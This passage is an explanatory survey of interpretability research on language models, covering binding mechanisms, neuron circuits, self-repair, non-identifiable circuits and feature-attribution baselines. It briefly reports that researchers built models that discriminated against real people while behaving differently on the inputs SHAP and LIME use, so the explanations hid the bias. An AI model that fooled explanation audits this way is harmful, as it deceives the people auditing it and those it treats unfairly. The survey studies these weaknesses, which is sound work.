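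In an ordinary run, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so the answer can't show which of them were at work. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore wrote pairs of texts that make them lead to different answers:

| | Text | Question |
|---|---|---|
| **Original** | Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. | What does Tim love? |
| **Counterfactual** | Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. | What does Ann love? |

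They ran the model on the counterfactual text and copied its activity at the final token, just before it retrieved the answer, into a run on the original text. The positional mechanism should then give "jam", because Ann is in the second clause of the counterfactual and jam is in the second clause of the original. The lexical mechanism should give "ale", which is what Ann loves in the original. The reflexive mechanism should give "pie", because the pointer leads to that word. If the patch has no effect, the model should still answer "tea".

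This test doesn't show whether the patch carries a pointer to the answer or the answer itself, because "pie" is also the correct answer to the counterfactual question. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the counterfactual answer to a word that was not in the original text, such as "cod". The model did not give that word, which suggests that the patch carried a pointer whose target was missing from the text. When they patched one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, it did give the new word.

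Earlier research attributed answers like these to the positional mechanism alone. That explanation works for lists of two or three clauses, which provided the strongest evidence for it, but it is incomplete for longer lists. In lists of 20 clauses, the positional mechanism still controls the answer when it points to the first or last clause. In the middle, it accounts for only about 20 per cent of answers, because the signal blurs and often leads to a nearby clause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also padded shorter lists with filler sentences until they were as long as the 20-clause texts. The results stayed close to those for the unpadded lists, so the number of clauses matters more than the length of the text.

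### Combining the three mechanisms

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each clause i a score Yᵢ:

Yᵢ = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex × [i = i_L] + w_ref × [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the clauses the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, so nearby clauses also get some support, and its width σ depends on where i_P is in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 for the clause its mechanism points to and 0 for every other. The weights w come from the data, and the lexical and reflexive weights vary with the clause.

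Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the patch described above the positional term adds 2 to the score for jam and 1 each to the scores for its neighbours, ale and pie. The lexical term adds 3 to ale, and the reflexive term adds 1 to pie. The scores are then 4 for ale, 2 for jam, 2 for pie and 0 for tea, which gives ale a probability of 78 per cent. Without the lexical term, ale's probability would be 15 per cent. The effects of the three terms add up exactly on the score scale but not on the probability scale, so whether the mechanisms interact depends on the scale, as it did for smoking and drinking.

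To fit the formula, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of 20 clauses with three items in each, such as a musician, a genre and an instrument. They averaged the output of Gemma 2 2B, a model with 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), over 150 patched runs for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R. They then compared the formula's predictions with averages they had not used to fit it. A similarity of 1 means that the two sets of probabilities are identical, and 0 means that they don't overlap. The columns show where the answer comes in its clause:

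| | Answer first | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All three mechanisms** | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| **Without positional** | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| **Without lexical** | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| **Without reflexive** | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| **Blurred positional only** | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| **Exact positional only (earlier account)** | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| **Equal chance for every clause** | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

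On average, the full formula scores 0.95 and the earlier account scores 0.44, which is worse than giving every clause an equal chance. The two mechanisms missing from the earlier account explain only part of that gap. The earlier account also treated position as more precise than it is. When position is allowed to be imprecise, it averages about 0.76 by itself.

The table also shows that the mixture depends on the question. When the answer comes first in its clause, as in "Who loves pie?", removing the lexical term makes almost no difference, while removing the reflexive term lowers the similarity to 0.69. When the answer comes last, the lexical term matters much more than the reflexive one. So although models use three mechanisms for this kind of task, an answer to "Who loves pie?" seems to depend almost entirely on two of them.

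These figures are limited because Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed terms from their formula rather than mechanisms from the model. The formula also describes averages over patched runs in which the mechanisms disagree, and it leaves out some interactions the researchers observed. For example, the lexical signal grew stronger when it pointed close to the positional one and weaker when it pointed close to the reflexive one.

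They found the same general pattern in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but fitted the formula to only two of them. For the second of those two, Qwen2.5 7B, the full formula scored 0.92 to 0.95 and the earlier account scored 0.51 to 0.57.

### How a model's design changes the mixture

All nine of those models encode token order with the same method, RoPE, in every layer. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, September 2026) extended the test to 22 models from eight families, with about 2 to 72 billion parameters. Thirteen used RoPE throughout, and the other nine were hybrids that encode position differently in different layers or leave it out of some.

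The positional mechanism had the largest share in all thirteen standard models, while the lexical or the reflexive mechanism had the largest share in all nine hybrids. Of the answers that Enouen and Galhotra could assign to one of the three mechanisms, 65 per cent were positional in Qwen2.5 72B and 22 per cent in Gemma 4 2B. These shares are frequencies in Deaven's sense, because they count how many patched answers followed each mechanism rather than dividing any one answer among the three.

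The 22 models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that another team had trained under the same conditions, each with 665 million parameters. The ratio of positional answers to lexical or reflexive ones was 0.30 in the standard version and 0.40 in a second version, where half of the layers could use only nearby tokens. In a third version, the remaining layers also had no position encoding, and the ratio fell to 0.14. The shift away from positional answers therefore appeared only in the version that combined both changes.

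They then trained a simple classifier to read each clause's place in the list from the model's internal activity. It was right 95 per cent of the time for the standard version and 83 per cent for the third, which suggests that the third relies less on position because it represents position less well. The design is only one influence, since even in the standard version 57 per cent of answers on their task were lexical.

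The third version did better on a set of 13 tests of long texts, scoring 58 to the standard version's 47. It did worse at picking out one label among four when the labels shared two of their four words. It was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the standard version. A model that retrieves by content has more trouble when several items have similar content, so the difference in mechanism helps to explain why the models make different errors.

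### How contributions add up to a fact

Researchers had already found that models can recall facts from their training through several mechanisms whose effects add together. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in the language model Pythia-2.8B. They found four mechanisms that raise the score for "Italy". Some attention heads raise the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others raise the scores of many country names, whatever the subject. Mixed heads do both, and MLPs also raise the scores of many words of the kind the prompt asks for.

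Most of these mechanisms could not produce the right answer alone. Suppose the Colosseum heads add 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", while the country heads add 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then has the highest score, 4, but either set of heads alone would leave a tie. The contributions to each score are additive in Mill's sense, but the answer depends on which score is highest, so it can require both sets of heads.

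The heads that respond to the subject do so even when the information they add is irrelevant. In a prompt about which country Michael Jordan is from, one of these heads still raises the score for "basketball". An explanation that listed every active process in the model would therefore include some that did not help produce the answer.

A later paper, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026), found a similar pattern for prompts in which a stated time determines the right answer. In four open-weight models, information about the time reaches the answer by two routes. One combines it with the representation of the subject, and the other carries it directly to the final token. The models use both routes for most prompts, and the two contributions add together, but their relative sizes vary from prompt to prompt.

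### Different neurons with the same effect

The company Goodfire published a demonstration in which Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answers "Simba" without 18 of its neurons. The demonstration shows that the answer depends on this group, but not whether all 18 neurons are necessary or whether a different group would have the same effect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) investigates these questions in smaller models, with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters.

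To answer the test question "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to identify Simba as the main character and then Scar as the killer of Simba's father. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those they had on the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Across three models and a set of similar two-step questions, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the values of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

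Twelve neurons have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tested all of them. This is a complete factorial experiment, which would be impractical with 12 causes in a pond. The effects were nearly additive. In the typical case, the sum of the single-neuron effects, scaled down by about a fifth, accounted for 84 to 90 per cent of the variation between subsets. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons showed an interaction above the threshold Yavuz had set.

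The full group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. Among the questions whose answer the full group flipped, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. (Yavuz judged these flips from the scores of the two answers, and did not check the non-overlapping subsets by having the model write out its answer.)

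Near-additive effects help explain why such alternatives exist. Suppose that "Scar" leads "Simba" by 2.5 points and that patching any one of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 1 point. Patching any three would flip the answer, so there are many alternatives that don't overlap. If the lead were 7.5 points, flipping the answer would take eight neurons, and any two groups of eight out of 12 must overlap. Consistent with this, Yavuz found non-overlapping subsets in 13 of 15 cases where the lead was below 4 points, but in only 4 of 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the 4-point cut-off after seeing some of the data, so this result needs a separate test.

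Patching either subset is enough to change the answer to "Simba", so the subsets are redundant causes of that change. They were not necessarily redundant causes of the original answer, "Scar". If disturbing either subset is enough to lose "Scar", both had to be undisturbed for the model to produce it. The experiment undermines the claim that one small group of neurons is the whole explanation, but it does not show that either group was unnecessary.

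Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that neurons can affect an answer without carrying anything specific to the question. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose the capital of a country from two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. The selected neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive and were similar on new questions. Replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals barely changed the preference, even though the other results suggest that these neurons are part of how the model identifies capitals.

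The neurons had almost the same values on every question. They may be necessary, like the oxygen around both lit and unlit matches, but they can't explain why the model chose Paris rather than Stockholm. Comparing them with random neurons would not have revealed this, because that comparison shows only that the selected neurons matter more than others.

The neurons in the two-step questions did better on this test, because values from other questions disrupted the answer. The same neurons also had much weaker effects on other questions. But the disruption means part of the original effect came from disturbing "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba".

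### When other components compensate

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. In self-repair, later components compensate for an ablated one, so the output changes less than the component's direct effect would suggest. Kevin Wang and colleagues reported an early case in 2022 in GPT-2 Small, a model with about 0.1 billion parameters. When they ablated heads that help complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", other heads contributed more to the right name.

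McGrath and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in a 7-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla. When they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tested individual heads on ordinary text in several families of models. In the paper's example, a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2 because other parts of the model make up the remaining 0.3. Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Possibly 30 per cent of the compensation came from the final rescaling step, which involves no backup component.

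More recent work has measured how far this can mislead. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, returned to the sentences about Mary and John in six Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They damaged heads that retrieve the right name and measured how far its lead over the wrong one fell. They then repeated the experiment while holding some of the responding heads at their normal output, including suppressing heads, which ordinarily reduce the right name's score. The results for the smallest and largest models, in logits, were:

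| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct contribution removed** | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| **Fall in the lead** | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| **Fall with backup heads held fixed** | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| **Fall with backup and suppressing heads held fixed** | 0.73 | 1.02 |

In the small model, the correct name's lead rose slightly after the ablation. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the retrieving heads did nothing, although they had been contributing 0.80. Biologists face the same problem when they disable a gene and see no change, but Gupta and colleagues could check how the rest of the system responded.

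The large model compensated for much less of the loss, so a single ablation would be less misleading in that model. The lead fell by another 0.30 when its backup heads could not respond, so they were still active. These results don't show how much self-repair to expect in the leading models, because they come from one kind of sentence and even the largest Pythia model is small by 2026 standards.

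### Backups and counterweights

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues against the idea, suggested by the word "compensate", that an idle component takes over when another fails, as the second rock would break the window if the first one missed. Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers reduced the signal in these core neurons step by step and measured what later components contributed at each step.

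If a backup switched on only when the signal was lost, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise. Instead, most contributions followed an almost straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

E is the later component's contribution to the verdict, and λ is the strength of the core signal. λ is 1 in an ordinary run, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it is reversed. "Own" is what the component contributes without the signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. With invented values of own = 1 and γ = −3, the component contributes −2 in an ordinary run and 1 when the signal is absent. This change comes from the component's existing response to the signal, though it can look as if the component began compensating only after the signal was removed.

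Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test on Wang's task followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found related evidence in unablated models. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had just added. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. This shows that opposition between components is common in ordinary runs, but not that it explains every case of self-repair.

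Gupta and colleagues' measurements suggest a mixture of mechanisms. When they ablated ten heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model made up 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression by suppressing heads, 0.51 from a net increase in other components' contributions, and most of the rest from rescaling. This does not contradict Ahmad and colleagues, because a component that gradually contributes more as the signal weakens also has a negative γ. But the straight line Ahmad and colleagues found is evidence about how components respond on a few tasks, and does not show that every such component was opposing the answer beforehand.

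An idle backup did not cause the original answer, just as a rock that flies through an empty frame does not break the window. A component that opposed the answer did affect its score, so in Humphreys's terms the model gave the answer because of the core neurons and despite the opposing component. Ablation alone can't distinguish these cases, since the score falls by less than expected in both.

Researchers can look for backups by ablating components together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a method that first removes a known set of heads in GPT-2 Small and then ablates others to see which have become more important. The method's results depend on starting with the right set. It scored 0.92 when the starting set included one wrong head and 0.74 when the set included four, where a score of 1 means the method ranks every known backup above every other head.

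Some behaviours have no backup that such a search can find. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search in four models for the circuits behind the concept of animacy. A circuit is a subset of components and connections said to produce a behaviour. After removing the circuit they had found, the researchers repeated the search on what was left and found no compact replacement that worked well. The search could still have missed a backup spread across many more connections.

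## When different analyses of the same model give different explanations

Two researchers who look for the circuit behind a model's answer may find different ones. The model may have several mechanisms, and each researcher may have found one of them. Or several descriptions may fit the same test results, even though not all of them are true of the model. The number of descriptions that fit depends on what the tests can distinguish, so it may differ from the number of mechanisms in the model. An explanation is non-identifiable if the tests could not single it out even with unlimited data. In the earlier lake example, the count of 373 fish likewise fitted two explanations.

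The three mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found for answering questions about lists are facts about the models, because each could be made to produce its own answer. Other disagreements are harder to classify. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of one mechanism in a neural network. A third paper found that both were partly correct, but that their results could not be compared because their methods differed.

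### Listing every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One of several ways to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second or the second without the first. Both give the right answer for all four possible pairs of inputs, but their intermediate steps differ.

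Researchers usually look for explanations in one of two ways. Some find a circuit and then interpret it. For this approach, Méloux and colleagues required the circuit to give the same output as the whole network on every input, and the interpretation to consistently match the activity of the circuit's neurons. Others propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. For this approach, Méloux and colleagues required perfect causal alignment. When they replaced the activity representing one of the algorithm's steps with the activity from another input, the output had to change exactly as the algorithm predicted.

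A great many explanations met these strict requirements. The XOR network had 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Searching from algorithms to the network found another 159. The number grew rapidly with network size. A network trained on images of handwritten digits had 3,209 valid circuits.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so each explanation had to pass few tests. Researchers can test a language model on far more inputs, but there are also far more possible explanations. By one common way of counting, GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections between its components, and any subset of them could be a circuit. Nobody can check every subset, so finding one circuit that passes the tests is no evidence that it is the only one.

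The same problem arises outside circuits, with "steering vectors", fixed lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that vectors at right angles to the original worked almost as well, so a vector that changes a trait is not necessarily how the model represents that trait. The paper also argues that researchers can recover a unique vector if they add assumptions, for example that only a few of its numbers differ from zero, though the uniqueness would then depend on those assumptions being correct.

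### How circuits change with the data

Some disagreements between analyses are just noise. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an opinion poll result. To find a circuit, researchers score how much each connection matters on each of many texts, average the scores and keep the connections with the highest averages. A small change in the averages can move a connection across the cut-off.

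The scores vary a great deal. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score was often about half its average. This variation comes from the model itself, since a connection can matter more for one text than for another. Exact scores take a long time to compute, so researchers usually approximate them. With a common approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

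To measure the effect on circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 random samples from the same set of texts and found a circuit for each. They compared circuits by their overlap, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 56 per cent across three models and three tasks. It was 79 per cent with newly generated texts and 80 per cent with reworded prompts.

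Changing the method could have a much larger effect. One task was to complete a range of years with a later year. In a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, one choice of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave a circuit of 10. The circuits shared three connections, or 8.6 per cent of all the connections found in either one. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the texts, so neither was clearly the better explanation.

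The two circuits for the sentences about Mary and John overlapped even less, by 7.1 per cent, but this is weaker evidence that there are two good explanations, because both circuits matched the model badly. They had nine and six connections, and each disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of the texts.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability. More texts and exact scores would reduce noise, but they would not help to choose between explanations that fit equally well. The two problems can look the same in practice, because either can lead researchers who repeat an analysis to a different circuit. As a provisional standard, Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 random samples is above 80 per cent.

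The explanation can also depend on the level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of whole components with circuits made of single neurons in five models. Component circuits were similar across examples of the same task, but also across unrelated tasks, because they consisted largely of the same MLPs. Neuron circuits differed between tasks, but also between examples of the same task. A researcher could therefore conclude that a model uses the same mechanism for everything or a new one for every example, depending on whether they study components or neurons.

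### Two analysts with different settings

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about one model if each chose reasonable settings. Mahale used GPT-2 Small and, again, the sentences about Mary and John. An analyst has to choose how to score connections, how to disable them, which altered texts to use, how to measure success, how large a circuit to accept and how to word the prompts. Mahale took every option from published software and also varied the random sample of prompts.

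After one scoring method failed to run, 15,840 combinations remained. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the required standard, which left 7,561. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement like one a company might file to explain its system. Each statement recorded whether the circuit was mainly in the model's early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed.

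If pᵢ is the share of combinations that led to statement i, the chance that two of them led to different statements is approximately

disagreement = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

There were nine different statements, and the disagreement was 73.2 per cent. The most common (41.1 per cent) attributed the behaviour to a distributed circuit in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5 per cent) to a sparse circuit in the late layers.

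Much of this disagreement comes from size. Mahale's circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections, and the controls show what happens when size matters less:

| Comparison | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| **All circuits, full statement** | 73.2% |
| **Same measure of success** | 59.4% |
| **Size left out of the statement** | 57.3% |
| **Size left out, and only circuits of equal size compared** | 27.1% |

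Circuit size also affects how the two most common statements should be read. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 connections pointed to the early layers, and they make up most of the 3,107 circuits that did. A circuit of that size contains nearly a third of the model's connections, so a small circuit in the late layers could lie entirely inside it, just as a partial explanation can be part of a fuller one. Mahale regards the two statements as contradictory, and they are if each is meant to identify where the behaviour mainly takes place. But both could be true if each only names connections that contribute.

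The same caution applies to Mahale's finding that the median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of its connections. A circuit of 10 connections can't overlap by more than 0.1 per cent with one of 10,000. Based on the sizes Mahale lists, about 47 per cent of pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4 per cent, even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

The 27.1 per cent is the most informative figure because differences in size can't explain it, but it averages very different cases. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections never disagreed with others of the same size, but random sets that large also always led to a single statement, so the circuits' agreement is little evidence about the model. Among circuits of equal size with 2,000 connections or fewer, about 45 per cent of pairs disagreed.

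Pairs of circuits still disagreed less often than pairs of random sets of connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and included size in the statement again, 27 per cent of pairs disagreed, compared with 42 per cent for the random sets. So the methods detect something about the model, but not enough for two analysts to rely on reaching the same conclusion.

The study covers one task and one small model from 2019. Its figures also depend on which combinations survived, because 52 per cent of those used the same measure of success, out of four. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, but had not run the repeat study when the paper appeared.

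### Whether different circuits implement one computation

The circuits in these results may differ only superficially, since different sets of connections might carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence for this interpretation.

The researchers used a simple copying task. The model reads a sequence of words such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and has to predict D. They ran the task with groups of words ranging from rare to common, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, two circuits for the same group of words overlapped by 38.5 per cent on average, and two for different groups by 36.6 per cent.

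When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections specific to one condition, such as rare words, to those found in all conditions, accuracy under the other conditions rose by 81 to 97 per cent as much as under the original one. This is evidence against a separate mechanism for rare words, because the connections in such a mechanism should help mainly with rare words. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

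The researchers also tested the models directly, without using the circuits. They copied a model's activity at the final position from one text into another. In the four larger models, this produced the first text's answer at least 94 per cent of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two texts used equally common words.

To check that their test could detect separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to use two. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy from the text or answer from a memorized table instead. In six models, they confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts by disabling different groups of components. Circuits for the same rule in these models overlapped by 79 per cent on average, compared with 21 per cent for circuits for different rules. The connections specific to one rule did not help with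 the other.

One computation can have many circuits partly because of how researchers extract them. The method removes connections one at a time and keeps a connection only if removing it changes the output enough. Suppose that two connections carry the same information and either is sufficient. The method removes whichever it tests first and must then keep the other, so the order of testing determines which connection appears in the circuit. Neither possible circuit shows that the model has both connections, so the test cannot support a claim that either circuit is the whole explanation.

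Mahale answered the reply by comparing which sentences the circuits got right. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60 per cent of sentences, but unrelated circuits with the same accuracy would have agreed nearly as often by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concluded that the circuits were not interchangeable and that the disagreement was not "one mechanism described in different words".

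Two findings weaken this answer. Mahale's smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so many comparisons involved circuits that did the task badly. And Bayat Makou's circuits might not pass the same test. In the four larger models, their average accuracy was between 88 and 96 per cent. If their errors were unrelated, two circuits that were each right 88 per cent of the time would agree on 0.88² + 0.12², or 79 per cent, of examples, and two that were right 96 per cent of the time would agree on 92 per cent. Bayat Makou and colleagues observed agreement of 78 to 93 per cent, which is close to that range. So two circuits may share a computation and still make unrelated errors, perhaps because each lacks different connections.

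The evidence for a single computation is good for the copying task, where the researchers tested for it in several ways. Even there, circuits defined by connections between components could hide differences at particular positions in the text or within a component. This evidence doesn't justify assuming a single computation for other tasks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one variant of a task can reproduce the model's behaviour poorly on another, as we would expect if the model used different mechanisms for them. Nobody has yet published the tests that would settle whether Mahale's circuits reflect a single computation, such as checking whether circuits of equal size and high accuracy share a core that is enough for the task.

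### When two interpretations are equivalent

Non-identifiability matters less if the rival explanations are equivalent. Méloux and colleagues mention classical mechanics, which has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations that use different quantities but predict the same motions. Few physicists would ask which one really governs a falling stone. Someone who wants only to predict and control a model might likewise be satisfied with several explanations, but someone who wants to know what the model is doing needs a way to tell whether the explanations describe different mechanisms or the same one in different words.

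In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The two procedures for XOR fail this test. They always give the same answer, but a network can follow the steps of one and not the other.

It is impossible to examine every network that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva use an approximation, which compares two models without first saying what either one does. They make variants of each model by changing parts that don't belong to its circuit. They then take two variants of model A and one of model B, and check whether the two A variants are at least as similar to each other inside as one of them is to the B variant. They repeat this many times and do the same with the roles reversed. If p and q are the proportions of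 "yes" results in the two directions, the score, which they call congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |p + q − 1|

If the models share an interpretation, the variants of A should be no closer to one another than to the variants of B, so both proportions are about 0.5 and the score is about 1. If variants are always closer to those of the same model than to those of the other, both proportions are 1 and the score is 0. Proportions of 0.9 give a score of 0.2.

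Sun and Toneva tried the method on networks whose workings they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six procedures, four that sorted the list and two that relied on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks that used the same procedure had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between networks that sorted in different ways, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The method could therefore detect that two ways of sorting have more in common than sorting and counting do, although all 600 networks were right at least 96 per cent of the time.

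They also applied it to the sentences about Mary and John. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models of two sizes shared a circuit for this task, and that Pythia models shared a different one. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds more widely, researchers could study a small model and apply the interpretation to a larger, equivalent model.

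For language models, however, the method starts from a circuit that someone has already found, because researchers must know which parts they can change without affecting the mechanism. If reasonable settings lead to different circuits, as in Mahale's study, they could also lead to different variants and scores. The method was tested on hand-built networks where this problem did not arise.

Equivalence also depends on the level of detail. If an interpretation specifies only inputs and outputs, every network that gives the same answers implements it, and sorting and counting become equivalent. If it specifies every neuron's activity, almost no two networks share an interpretation. Two analysts therefore have to agree on a level before they can ask whether their explanations are equivalent. If the explanations aren't equivalent, the analysts still need an experiment on the model where the explanations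 predict different results.

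## How to judge an explanation of a model's output

Someone who asks why a model gave a particular output may get a list of scores for the parts of the input, a description of the mechanisms inside the model, or the model's own account of its reasons. Any of these can be true, partial or false, and each needs different evidence.

### Scores for input features

A bank's model might calculate a credit score from an applicant's income, debts and other details, which researchers call features. A feature attribution gives each feature a number meant to show how much it raised or lowered the score for one applicant. SHAP, a popular tool, calculates these numbers using the Shapley value, with the features as the causes that share the effect.

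The Shapley value depends on what would happen without each cause. A credit model can't run without an income, though, so anyone who wants to "remove" the applicant's income has to put another figure in its place. These substitute figures form the baseline. Suppose a model's score is twice the applicant's income minus three times their debts, both in thousands of euros. An applicant who earns 30 and owes 10 scores 30, and the bank refuses the loan. The two features don't interact, so each one's Shapley value is the change in the score when we replace the baseline figure with the applicant's own:

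| Baseline | Income | Debts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No income and no debts** | +60 | −30 | +30 |
| **Average applicant (earns 32, owes 4)** | −4 | −18 | −22 |
| **Average successful applicant (earns 45, owes 8)** | −30 | −6 | −36 |

All three rows are correct. Debts are the main reason this applicant scored below the average applicant, and income is the main reason they scored below the average successful applicant. Their income counts in their favour when the comparison is with someone who has no income. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that data of this kind rarely has a neutral reference point, so the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the result. Many tools avoid a single baseline by averaging over a sample of real people, but *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that different samples can define different Shapley values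 for the same prediction.

When features are correlated, we also have to choose whether to account for the correlation. Suppose half of a bank's applicants live in the north and have high incomes, and the rest live in the south and have low incomes. The model uses only income, giving 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one. A northerner scores 1, which is 0.5 above the average. If we replace each feature without regard to the other, income gets the whole 0.5 and region gets nothing. If we instead fill in a missing income with what people in that region earn, region predicts the score as well as income does, and each gets 0.25. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that these two methods agree only when the features are independent. The second result correctly shows that region predicts the score, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know which features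 the model used.

The first method has a weakness too, because it tests the model on people who don't exist, such as northerners with low incomes. Sarpong and Commey describe how Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the unrealistic inputs used by SHAP and a similar tool, LIME. The resulting explanations hid the discrimination.

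A set of scores is true if it correctly reports how this model's output depends on the features, given a stated baseline and way of filling in missing features. It is partial if it lists only the largest scores. It is false if the model doesn't depend on the features in the way the scores imply. One check is to replace the numbers the model learned with random ones. If the scores don't change a great deal, they were not describing the model. Guided backpropagation, a method for explaining how models classify images, failed this check. Scores that pass can still mislead anyone who takes them for facts about the world. For example, a negative score for debts describes how debts affect the model's output, but it doesn't show that debts cause people to default.

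### When attribution methods disagree

Explanation methods often rank the same features differently. Sarpong and Commey report that Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME on credit risk. The two tools had eight of their top ten features in common, but only one of their top three. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home outright, ranked eleventh in SHAP. The rankings of the eight shared features had a correlation of 0.43, which means that about 20 of the 28 possible pairs were in the same order. That could easily happen by chance. A bank would get similar lists of important features from either tool, but the main reason it gave an applicant could depend on which tool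 it used.

Some attribution methods agree with each other more than others do. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested scores for 116 features that researchers had extracted from a language model's internal activity. The scores from SHAP and two gradient-based methods, which measure how steeply the output changes with each feature, agreed moderately to strongly. The weights of a simple classifier were largely unrelated to all three.

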